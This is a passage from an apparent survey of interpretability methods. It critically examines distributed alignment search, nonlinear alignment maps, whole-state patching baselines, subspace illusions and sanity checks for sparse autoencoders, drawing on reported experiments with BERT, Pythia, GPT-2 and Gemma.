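Sutter and colleagues first repeated the equality task used to introduce DAS, in which the network decides whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false. Guessing gives an IIA of 50%. In Geiger and colleagues' original experiment, linear DAS gave these results for a three-layer network with 16 units per layer, at the largest subspace size they tried. Each figure is the best of three runs, measured on training data:

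| Hypothesis | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network computes both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| It computes only w = x | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| It stores the identity of w | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Linear maps also did much worse at the third layer in Sutter and colleagues' version, which might suggest that the network computes the equalities early and has merged them into an answer by then. With a ten-layer RevNet of width 16 as the alignment map, IIA was close to 100% at every layer for both equality hypotheses, so it no longer helped to locate the computation.

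Accuracy for the hypothesis about the identity of w stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, even though, by the theorem, a perfect map exists. The RevNet exceeded 99% on its training data when it had 1,000 training examples, but didn't exceed 55% when it had 1,280,000. Sutter and colleagues conclude that this RevNet probably lacked the capacity to fit the larger set. The task is also hard because the network places inputs with the same two equality values very close together. At the third layer, the closest such pairs were about 45 times closer than the closest pairs with different values. A practical nonlinear map therefore can't support every hypothesis, but it can memorize a small training set even for a hypothesis that fails on a large one.

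The most complex RevNet also reached more than 80% IIA on the first layer of a randomly initialized, untrained network, for the hypothesis with both equalities (best of five runs). Simpler maps reached high IIA only as the network's training progressed.

With a one-layer RevNet on the first layer of the trained network, average IIA rose when either the map's width or the number of swapped coordinates (k) increased. So although one coordinate per variable is enough in theory, learned maps benefit from having more. Comparisons between nonlinear maps therefore have to match k as well as depth and width.

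A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task was to compute

(a and b) or (b and c),

where a, b and c are each an equality between two input vectors. The *And-Or-And* algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c" separately. The *And-Or* algorithm computes b and "a or c", then combines them with "and". Both always give the same answer, but their intermediate variables differ. If a and c are false, for example, "a and b" and "b and c" are both false regardless of b.

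Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the And-Or-And variables in its second layer, and another to store the And-Or variables there. They then tested each network against both algorithms. The linear maps gave these approximate results at the second layer:

| Algorithm built into the network | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | 100% | 75% |
| And-Or | 65% | 100% |

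Linear DAS identified the right algorithm in both cases. With RevNets, the gap between the two algorithms almost disappeared in the And-Or-And network, and both reached 100% in the And-Or network. These results are more direct evidence against unrestricted maps than the theorem, because they concern maps that gradient descent found.

However, the test favored linear maps. Training had assigned each variable to its own group of neurons, which guaranteed that a linear map could find it. The result doesn't show that linear DAS would identify the right algorithm in a network with a nonlinear encoding.

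### Language models

For language models, Sutter and colleagues used *indirect object identification*, the same kind of sentence completion with names that MIB uses. The hypothesis has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA (as in "Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to Juana"). The possible answers are the first tokens of the two names.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, swapping half of the coordinates at the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a nonlinear map, IIA was perfect at initialization for all four sizes. It was lower in the fully trained 31M and 70M models than in their untrained versions. They suggest that late in training, the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder to extract.

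For the 410M model, they also varied the depth of the map and followed IIA through training:

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Linear | roughly follows the model's own accuracy and approaches 100% only at the end |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | reaches 100% as training progresses |
| RevNet, 4 layers | mostly near 100%, with a dip around step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 8 layers | near 100% at every step, including initialization |

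The model starts to learn the task only around step 3,000, so the eight-layer map's score is not a reliable sign of when the model acquired the ability. The linear map's score is at least a rough one. Even the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that that map was also learning part of the task.

These maps were hard to train. For an untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five 410M models trained from different random seeds, they failed to find a good map for one of them, even though that model had learned the task. They suspect that better tuning would have helped. A low IIA from a nonlinear map may therefore reflect a failed search, so comparisons have to match tuning effort too.

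### How much can linear DAS fit?

Linear maps are much more constrained but can still find some structure in an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on randomly initialized networks that performed at chance on the equality task. The input had 16 dimensions, and they varied the number of hidden units. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance. In networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input, IIA increased, as they had expected, because a larger random network gives DAS more accidental structure to search.

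Ming's (2026) blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* reports that the highest of these scores was 0.64, for a network with 256 times as many hidden dimensions as input dimensions. Geiger and colleagues see the check as evidence that DAS can't construct entirely new behavior from random structure. That is fair for small networks, but a score of 0.64 where chance is 0.50 means the baseline depends on width, so researchers should measure it again for each network size.

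Ming's own experiment applied similar checks to BERT, which Geiger and colleagues had not done. The model decides whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The hypothesis has two variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether the first word implies the second. A negation reverses the answer. DAS assigned 256 of the 768 dimensions at layer 9 to each variable. These were the scores:

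| Condition | IIA |
|---|---|
| Trained BERT, three seeds | 0.872, 0.892, 0.952 |
| Random weights, 64 dimensions per variable | 0.360 |
| Random weights, 128 dimensions | 0.385 |
| Random weights, 256 dimensions | 0.393 |
| Trained BERT, shuffled counterfactual labels | 0.507 |
| Trained BERT, hypothesis with random variables | 0.503 |

In the shuffled condition, Ming kept the same pairs of inputs but randomly reassigned the predicted outputs among them. The large gap between trained and random weights is good evidence that linear DAS depended on what BERT had learned. Ming describes the scores for random weights as well below the chance level of 0.50, but the metric may explain this. The randomized model's task score was 0.333, which is the average F1 score a model gets on two equally common classes by always giving the same answer. If Ming computed IIA as an F1 score too, the IIA scores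 of 0.36 to 0.39 are close to what a constant answer would get.

If Ming scored the maps on new pairs, any method trained on shuffled labels would get about 0.50, so the training loss is more informative. The loss was 77 with the correct labels and 680 with the shuffled ones, so DAS also failed to fit the shuffled labels during training.

Linear DAS failed to fit the shuffled labels even though choosing two orthogonal 256-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space involves 196,608 degrees of freedom, far more than the 24,000 training pairs. The fixed layers above the swap may have limited what DAS could fit, or five passes through the data may have been too few. Repeating the test with more passes and several learning rates would help to distinguish these explanations. Despite this failure, linear DAS isn't limited to finding what the network already does, as its results on CausalGym's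 control task show.

Ming also randomized BERT one layer at a time, starting from the top:

| Parts randomized | Task score | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Output classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |

Ming considers this a pass because IIA falls as randomization removes learned weights. But with layers 10 and 11 randomized, IIA was still about 0.70, even though the model could no longer do the task. The trained layers below still supplied useful activations, and DAS apparently found directions that moved the random layers' output in the predicted way. So even with a linear map, IIA can be high in a network that can't perform the task.

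When k is large, a linear map can also suggest that a network represents a variable it doesn't. On the same BERT task, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that controlled whether one word implied the other, with an IIA of 100%. They then split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one word, so the network was storing the two words rather than the relation between them. In the example with x and y, swapping both coordinates would lead to the same mistake without a nonlinear map.

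### Whether the maps generalize

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent will find it or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting. An obvious response is to accept an alignment only if it holds on inputs that weren't used to fit the map.

In the experiment with names, the main results used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names on the 410M model, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained network. For the trained network, the nonlinear map still scored 100%, and the linear map's score remained fairly high. The earlier success on untrained models had probably depended on memorizing names.

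Testing on new inputs doesn't always solve the problem. In the equality task, the inputs are random vectors, so the test inputs were new, but RevNets exceeded 80% on an untrained network. A map can learn a general rule for comparing two vectors, as φ did in the example with x and y. That rule will work on new vectors even if the network never compares them.

A researcher can check for this by training the same kind of map, with the same k and training pairs, on an untrained copy of the network. Suppose replacing a linear map with a RevNet raises IIA from 60% to 95% on the trained network and from 50% to 90% on the untrained one. The trained network gains 35 points and the untrained one gains 40, so the improvement is not evidence that training produced a nonlinear encoding. It would be much stronger evidence if the untrained network had stayed at 50%.

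However, the untrained network used as a control can have useful features of its own. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) discusses random networks that perform structured tasks, and notes earlier work in which untrained image networks had features nearly as useful as those of trained networks. A random network may also preserve input details that training discards, which can make it easier to align than the trained network, as with the smallest Pythia models. The difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores therefore measures how training changed what the map can do, but doesn't isolate the map's own contribution.

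Restricting the map to rotations avoids most of these problems, but it assumes that the encoding is linear. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to the older debate about probe complexity. They lean toward the linear hypothesis because linear IIA follows the 410M model's accuracy, but they say they can't justify this formally. They also report a case that may count against it. As networks learned the task with a, b and c, linear IIA for And-Or-And rose in the last two layers and then fell, while RevNet IIA stayed near 100%. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the networks might have switched from a linear to a nonlinear encoding. The RevNet scores can't confirm this, because RevNets often exceeded 80% on the untrained versions of these networks too.

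## Does a larger effect at equal dimension mean a better subspace?

A linear map that swaps a single direction can still produce effects that come from its training. In CausalGym, where every method swaps one direction, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, even though whole-state patching copies the complete activation, including the part along the DAS direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of this excess to the training objective. Their analysis explains how one subspace can have a much larger effect than another of equal rank without describing the network better.

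### How a part can have more effect than the whole

Suppose that the base input calls for one answer and the source input for another. Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, and let δ = h_s − h_b, as before. For small changes, z behaves like the weighted sum in the earlier coin-toss example, with its gradient w as the weights, so swapping along a unit direction p changes z by (w·p)(p·δ). The average over many pairs is pᵀMp, where

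M = ½ E[wδᵀ + δwᵀ]

and E stands for the average. M is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. To first order, Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that:

- a single direction has effect pᵀMp, which is at most λ₁
- a rank-k subspace has effect tr(PᵀMP), which is at most λ₁ + … + λ_k
- whole-state patching has effect tr M, the sum of all the eigenvalues

The effects of patching each direction in a full orthogonal set therefore add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

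In their two-dimensional example, the source differs from the base by δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is w = (1, 1). M then has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), a trace of 1, and eigenvalues of 1.207 and −0.207:

| What is swapped | Change in the activation | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Top eigenvector, (0.92, 0.38) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
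| Direction at right angles to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The two inputs have the same second coordinate, but patching along the top eigenvector changes it, and the output is sensitive to that change. Whole-state patching also includes the opposite change from the last row, so the two cancel. The direction (1, 0) matches the difference between the inputs exactly, but it has a smaller effect than the top eigenvector.

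If all pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible excess depends only on the angle θ between that direction and the average change in the activation:

λ₁ / tr M = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The ratio is 1.207 at 45° (the angle in the example), 1.5 at 60° and about 3.4 at 80°. The direction that reaches this maximum lies halfway between the gradient and the average change. Swapping along either the gradient or the average change has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. A difference in means points along the average change, so it should not exceed that effect, but an objective that rewards larger effects favors a mixture of the two directions.

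### Replacing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory at the *readout*, the last layer's activation at the last token. The output depends only on this activation, so patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They use this *total effect*, T, as their unit.

They used 90 tasks from published sources and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, which gave 1,168 usable combinations of task and model. In each, they trained rank-one DAS from the same three starting directions with several objectives and measured the effects on test pairs:

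| Objective | What it rewards | Effect at the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual DAS loss | a high probability for the source's answer | 1.64 to 3.00 T (medians per model) |
| CDAS divergence | the same next-token distribution as the source run | 0.91 to 1.06 T (medians per model) |
| Squared error | an effect equal to T on each pair | a median of 3.0% away from T |

Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the source's answer has a probability of 1. The source run rarely reaches that probability, so the loss keeps rewarding effects beyond T. In the running example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes a movie review with "great" or "terrible", and cross-entropy DAS moves the answer by 3.0 T. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 T. Angles measured on training pairs, before any direction was trained, predicted the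 actual maximum with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. This check excludes Gemma-2-9B, which compresses large output scores and fits the linear approximation less well.

Cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could. Nearly all the exceptions were tasks where the base's answer, "ever", was already very improbable, so suppressing it further did little to reduce the cross-entropy loss.

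IIA is also higher with the excess effect. The median IIA per model ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 for cross-entropy DAS, 0.93 to 0.97 for whole-state patching and 0.86 to 0.94 for the squared-error objective. At the readout, IIA for whole-state patching is the network's own accuracy on the source inputs. DAS can therefore get a higher IIA than the network's own behavior would give, while the squared-error objective has the lowest IIA even though it best reproduces the size of the network's effect.

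Testing on new inputs doesn't remove the excess, although it did reveal memorized names in the experiments with nonlinear maps. On held-out sentence templates for the task with two names, cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in all 13 models tested. An intervention that pushes the model toward the source's answer on every input will also do so on new inputs. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction, but mainly because no single direction could exceed T on those sentences.

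A larger DAS effect in a larger model also doesn't mean that DAS found a better subspace there, because the maximum possible effect can grow with model size too. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the effect of cross-entropy DAS, measured in units of T, grew by a median of 16% to 29% per task, and the maximum possible effect grew even more.

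### From rank 1 to rank 64

Reducing k doesn't solve the problem, because with two possible answers and one shared gradient direction, the maximum effect is the same at every rank below d. The measurements are consistent with this. In each model outside Gemma-2, the median effect of cross-entropy DAS at ranks 2 to 64 was 0.97 to 1.01 times its rank-one effect.

Rank matters more when there are many possible answers. On the name task with twenty names, DAS reached 0.15 to 0.23 T at rank 1 and 1.13 to 1.60 T at rank 16. Different names need different output directions, so a single direction can't capture the full effect for all of them. For instance, if w = δ = (1, 0) for one pair and w = δ = (0, 1) for another, whole-state patching has an average effect of 1, but no single direction can have an average effect above ½. On such tasks, a small k can understate what the network does, and a larger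 k can overstate it.

### Inside the network

At earlier layers, the effect of whole-state patching, G, is no longer known in advance, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it for 78 tasks in the six smallest models, treating each part of the sentence at every second layer as a separate site. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

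Whole-state patching could look weak at a site because a second site must be patched at the same time. To allow for this, they also computed G*, which is the effect of patching the site alone or the effect it adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger on the training pairs. The DAS effect still exceeded G* at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though G* was not significantly above zero. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 T.

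Much of the excess involves attention weights, which determine how much one token position takes from another. Swapping along a learned direction can raise the last position's attention to the patched site even when whole-state patching doesn't change it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base values, the total excess of DAS over G fell by 58%, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect.

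The choice of target mattered here too. Training with squared error to match T produced effects above G at most sites, because only part of the total effect passes through any one site. Training with the same loss to match G produced effects close to G, as did an untrained difference in means. The first-order theory is less reliable inside the network, where DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites. The comparison with G doesn't depend on that theory, because both effects are measured directly.

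### CausalGym's ranking against whole-state patching

Tanyel and Ayvaz divided CausalGym's published scores by the benchmark's score for whole-state patching. Across nine model sizes, the median ratio ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 for DAS and from 0.41 to 0.56 for PCA.

They also found that the released code passes the base and source token positions to the intervention in the wrong order, so some swaps use the wrong token on 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected the order and reran those tasks on the five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The score for difference in means rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and linear probes reached 0.96–1.00. PCA and k-means stayed at 0.12–0.36, while retrained DAS scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching. The published averages for Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, quoted earlier, therefore probably understate how well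 difference in means and the probes perform.

For Pythia-6.9B, the published median ratios are 2.47 for DAS and 0.41 for PCA, where 1 is the effect of patching the whole state. About 70% of the gap between them lies above 1, so that part isn't evidence that DAS found more of what the network does. The rest does count against PCA, which misses more than half of the effect of patching the whole state.

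The excess can also distort a map of where the network processes information. On a CausalGym task where "No" at the start of a sentence makes "any" a likely continuation, whole-state patching in Pythia-1B has its largest effect at the first word in early layers and at subsequent words in later layers. DAS still has an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T at the first word in layers 6 to 8, where G* is at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of this effect.

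### A check to report with each learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned direction or subspace:

1. Measure G* at the same site, with a confidence interval. At the readout, it equals T.
2. Report the learned effect divided by G*. If the interval for this ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected.
3. If G* is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't treat the effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

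They also recommend repeating the intervention with attention frozen. The check needs no gradients and at most five patched runs per test pair, besides the runs on training pairs that choose the second site. For the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", it gives:

| Site | DAS effect (T) | G* (T) | Ratio | Removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
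| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

Patching the whole state has about five times as much effect at "sweet" in layer 8 as at "cherished" in layer 10, but "cherished" would look more important if we compared only the DAS effects.

This reference works when the hypothesis predicts the answer the source input would produce. In the equality task and in RAVEL, copying the whole activation also changes things that should stay the same, so a higher IIA than that of whole-state patching can be a sign of success.

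A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a direction is the right one, either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda give a counterexample in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

### The dispute over subspace illusions

Their example is a network that turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate is *disconnected*, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it is always zero on real inputs, but changing it would change the output. The third carries x to the output.

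Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5, because the difference in the disconnected first coordinate activates the dormant second one. Both swaps have rank 1 and the same effect as whole-state patching, so neither rank nor effect size can distinguish them.

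Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing sentences with names. They trained DAS directions for the order of the names at two places in layer 8: the hidden units of the feed-forward block, or MLP, and the residual stream. The scores show how far a swap reduces the log odds of the correct name, and a score above 100% means that the average preference is reversed:

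| Place | Whole activation | DAS direction | DAS direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

They conclude that the MLP direction works mainly through a dormant pathway, and that the residual-stream direction is faithful to the network's computation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because the third coordinate in the small network would also fail it. Removing that part from the coordinate's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that swapping along this remainder keeps only 20% of the effect.

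That calculation leaves the remaining vector shortened, whereas a subspace swap requires a vector of length one. Rescaled, the vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), with an output of 5, so the whole effect remains. But the illusory direction also passes the test, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same vector. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden coordinates exchanges the roles of the two directions.

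Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the evidence from real models. The MLP direction has an IIA of only 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a log-odds score can reach about 50% when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the log odds halfway is important even if it can't flip the answer alone. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will overfit, which is plausible because one direction has thousands of degrees of freedom.

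The two groups also disagree about what would count as an illusion. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Which view is right depends on the claim being made. Intervening on the MLP direction can change GPT-2's preference, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 normally carries the order of the names through that MLP, since copying all of the MLP's hidden units has an effect of −8%. Even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, has an effect 17 points larger than whole-state patching, so its score overstates the network's own effect.

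### Activations that the network never produces

Activating a dormant direction puts the network in a state that ordinary inputs don't produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested how common such states are. They compared natural and altered activations for patching with mean differences, sparse autoencoders and DAS, using Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. All three methods shifted the activations away from their natural distribution.

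Some of these shifts are harmless. The shift may be in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, or the swap may not cross a decision boundary even though it combines two values that never occur together. Grant and colleagues call a shift *pernicious* if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use, or if it changes behavior in ways that the test inputs don't reveal. A normally unused pathway can produce the predicted answer and so raise IIA.

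Checking the size of the change is not enough to detect this. The part of δ that lies in a subspace is never longer than δ itself, so a swap can activate an unused pathway without making an unusually large change. In the two-dimensional example, the top eigenvector moves the activation less than whole-state patching does, but partly along a coordinate that doesn't vary across inputs. Grant and colleagues instead add a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones along the directions that matter for the hypothesis. On synthetic tasks, the penalty improved results on inputs outside the training distribution. They present it as a first step, and it hasn't resolved the problem for language models.

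### A subspace that controls the answer but has the wrong label

A subspace can reliably control the answer and still represent something other than what the researcher thinks. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) applied DAS to three instruction-tuned language models verifying arithmetic. The subspace it found could steer incorrect predictions toward correct ones, as one would expect if it represented arithmetic truth.

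On held-out examples, however, a probe trained to read the true answer from this subspace performed at chance, while a probe trained to read the model's own prediction was perfectly accurate. The subspace represented the answer the model was going to give, whether or not it was right. When prompted to reason step by step, the models corrected their answers without using the subspace.

If a model's predictions nearly always match the true answers, neither IIA nor a probe can show which of the two a subspace represents. To separate them, the researcher has to include enough examples that the model gets wrong and train separate probes for the truth and for the prediction. Comparing SVD and DAS at the same k wouldn't reveal that a subspace represents the prediction instead of the truth, because both methods could find the prediction signal and score well.

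## How should sparse autoencoders be matched to their baselines?

Two subspaces of rank 16 are clearly matched in dimensionality. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), "number of dimensions" could mean three different things. An SAE rewrites an activation h in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The vector z has one entry for each *feature* in the dictionary, and σ sets most entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activation ĥ. An SAE therefore has three budgets:

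- **Dictionary size (m):** how many features it has in total.
- **L0:** how many features are active (nonzero) on an average input.
- **Selected features (K):** how many features a researcher reads or swaps for a particular task.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with m = 73,728 and, in their main comparison, L0 = 160. The activations come from Gemma-2-2B and have 2,304 dimensions, so the dictionary is 32 times as large as the activation. If a researcher selects 16 of these features to control one attribute, the SAE's size could be given as 73,728, 160 or 16. The right number depends on the baseline:

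| Baseline | What to match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PCA or DAS subspace, in a swap | K = k | both move the activation along that many directions |
| Probe on k principal components | K = k | both classifiers read that many numbers |
| PCA, for reconstruction | L0 = k | both rebuild each activation from that many directions |
| Another SAE or a random dictionary | m, L0 and K | all three can change the score |

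For swaps, the first row holds only if the researcher adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, h − ĥ. Otherwise the swap also removes the part of h that the SAE did not reconstruct, which can lie in any direction.

A linear probe on the whole activation takes 2,304 inputs, so an SAE probe with a small K cannot match it in dimensionality. One can instead compare the two probes at equal control accuracy, or compare their usefulness without matching them.

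### Choosing 16 features out of 73,728

Matching K to the rank of a DAS subspace doesn't match capacity. The number of ways to choose 16 features is

73,728! / (16! × 73,712!) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁶⁴ ≈ 2²¹⁴.

Choosing 16 of the 2,304 principal components gives about 2¹³⁴ possibilities. Choosing 16 SAE features gives about 2²¹⁴, because the list of features is 32 = 2⁵ times as long and each of the 16 choices therefore adds 5 to the exponent. Even so, selecting SAE features can't fit every pattern of yes-or-no outcomes on more than 214 training pairs. A rank-16 DAS subspace has 16 × 2,288 = 36,608 degrees of freedom, so selected SAE features fall between selected components and DAS in capacity.

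The SAE has about 340 million weights, but that number is a poor measure of its capacity to fit a task. The SAE is trained without task labels, so its weights can't adapt to them.

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a direction close to a given target, even if its directions are random. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the target. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 and captures roughly 19 times as much of the target's squared length as an average one. This advantage can carry over to new data because the chosen direction is actually closer to the target. A fair control for an SAE should therefore choose from a dictionary of the same size.

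### Frozen baselines

Korznikov and colleagues built such controls by training SAEs with some of their weights restricted:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the encoder learns freely, but every decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

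All versions had the same dictionary size, target L0, training text, data order and hyperparameters. They also shared an initialization, except that the main results use whichever of two random distributions worked better for each baseline. For the frozen decoder, this was the distribution with the activations' covariance, as in the random subspaces described earlier.

In the main results, the baselines come close to fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a short description of a feature to predict which texts activate it. Guessing would give 0.5. Sparse probing predicts a concept from the single best feature, and causal editing uses RAVEL's Disentangle score.

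No single baseline achieved all three results. These are the scores at layer 12 for BatchTopK, an SAE design that keeps only the largest feature activations in each batch:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, K = 1 | Probing, K = 5 | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
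| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but falls 13 points below the trained SAE on probing with five features. The results support the claim that some restricted SAE comes close to the trained one on each metric, but not the broader claim that random baselines match SAEs. A high score on any one of these metrics alone is therefore weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

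Korznikov and colleagues also tested a second layer of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using three seeds. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Tests with three seeds have little power, so the other comparisons don't show that the trained SAE and the baselines perform equally well. The editing scores at these two layers are also hard to interpret, because an intervention that does nothing scores close to 0.5 on RAVEL. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52.

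Small gaps are also doubtful because SAEBench, the suite that supplied the probing test, has reliability problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin advises against using two of its metrics, which failed the audit badly, and reports that the others were noisier on repeated runs of the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

### What a nearly random dictionary can still learn

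The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can be written as 0.8u + 0.6f, where u is the starting direction and f is a unit vector orthogonal to u. Training can set f freely within that constraint, so each feature can have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, about 29 times the typical chance value.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline can't be finding true features, because the chance that a given feature direction lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a learned direction with a cosine of 1 to the true direction, but the cosine could still be 0.6. In a swap, the component along the true direction could then change the output as intended while the random component has little effect.

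Their test of tighter limits is consistent with this. The third column gives the highest cosine a feature could reach with a direction at right angles to its start:

| Version | Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with f | Explained variance | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | none | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
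| Soft-frozen | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, same kind of start | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Letting each decoder direction rotate by up to 18 degrees from its initial position (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95) raises the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. Much of the soft-frozen baseline's success at editing therefore comes from training its decoder. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, though its encoder still learns which inputs should activate each feature.

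Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, compared an SAE with a random dictionary that had no training except for one global activation threshold. The task was to match equivalent items across systems, such as the same theorem in two proof languages. They encoded each item with the SAE, gave more weight to rare features, and ranked candidates by similarity. Both dictionaries had 131,072 features, the same weighting and similar average L0 (122.6 and 127.8).

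The trained SAE was significantly better than the random dictionary in 16 of 17 comparisons. For matching theorems from Lean 4 to HOL Light, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the random dictionary 0.35, where 1 means always ranking the right theorem first. The unencoded activation scored 0.54, so encoding with the random dictionary made matching worse. This is good evidence that SAE training can find useful structure on a task where dictionary size and sparsity aren't enough.

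But L0 was matched only on average. The random dictionary's median was 50 active features per token, and 11% of its features never fired on the calibration sample. Some of the gap may therefore come from the random dictionary using one threshold for all features, whereas the trained SAE has a separate threshold for each. Comparing against a frozen encoder with learned thresholds would test this.

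Another baseline randomizes the network instead of the dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on randomly initialized Pythia models often get interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. So a feature with a clear description may reflect regularities in the text rather than anything the network learned.

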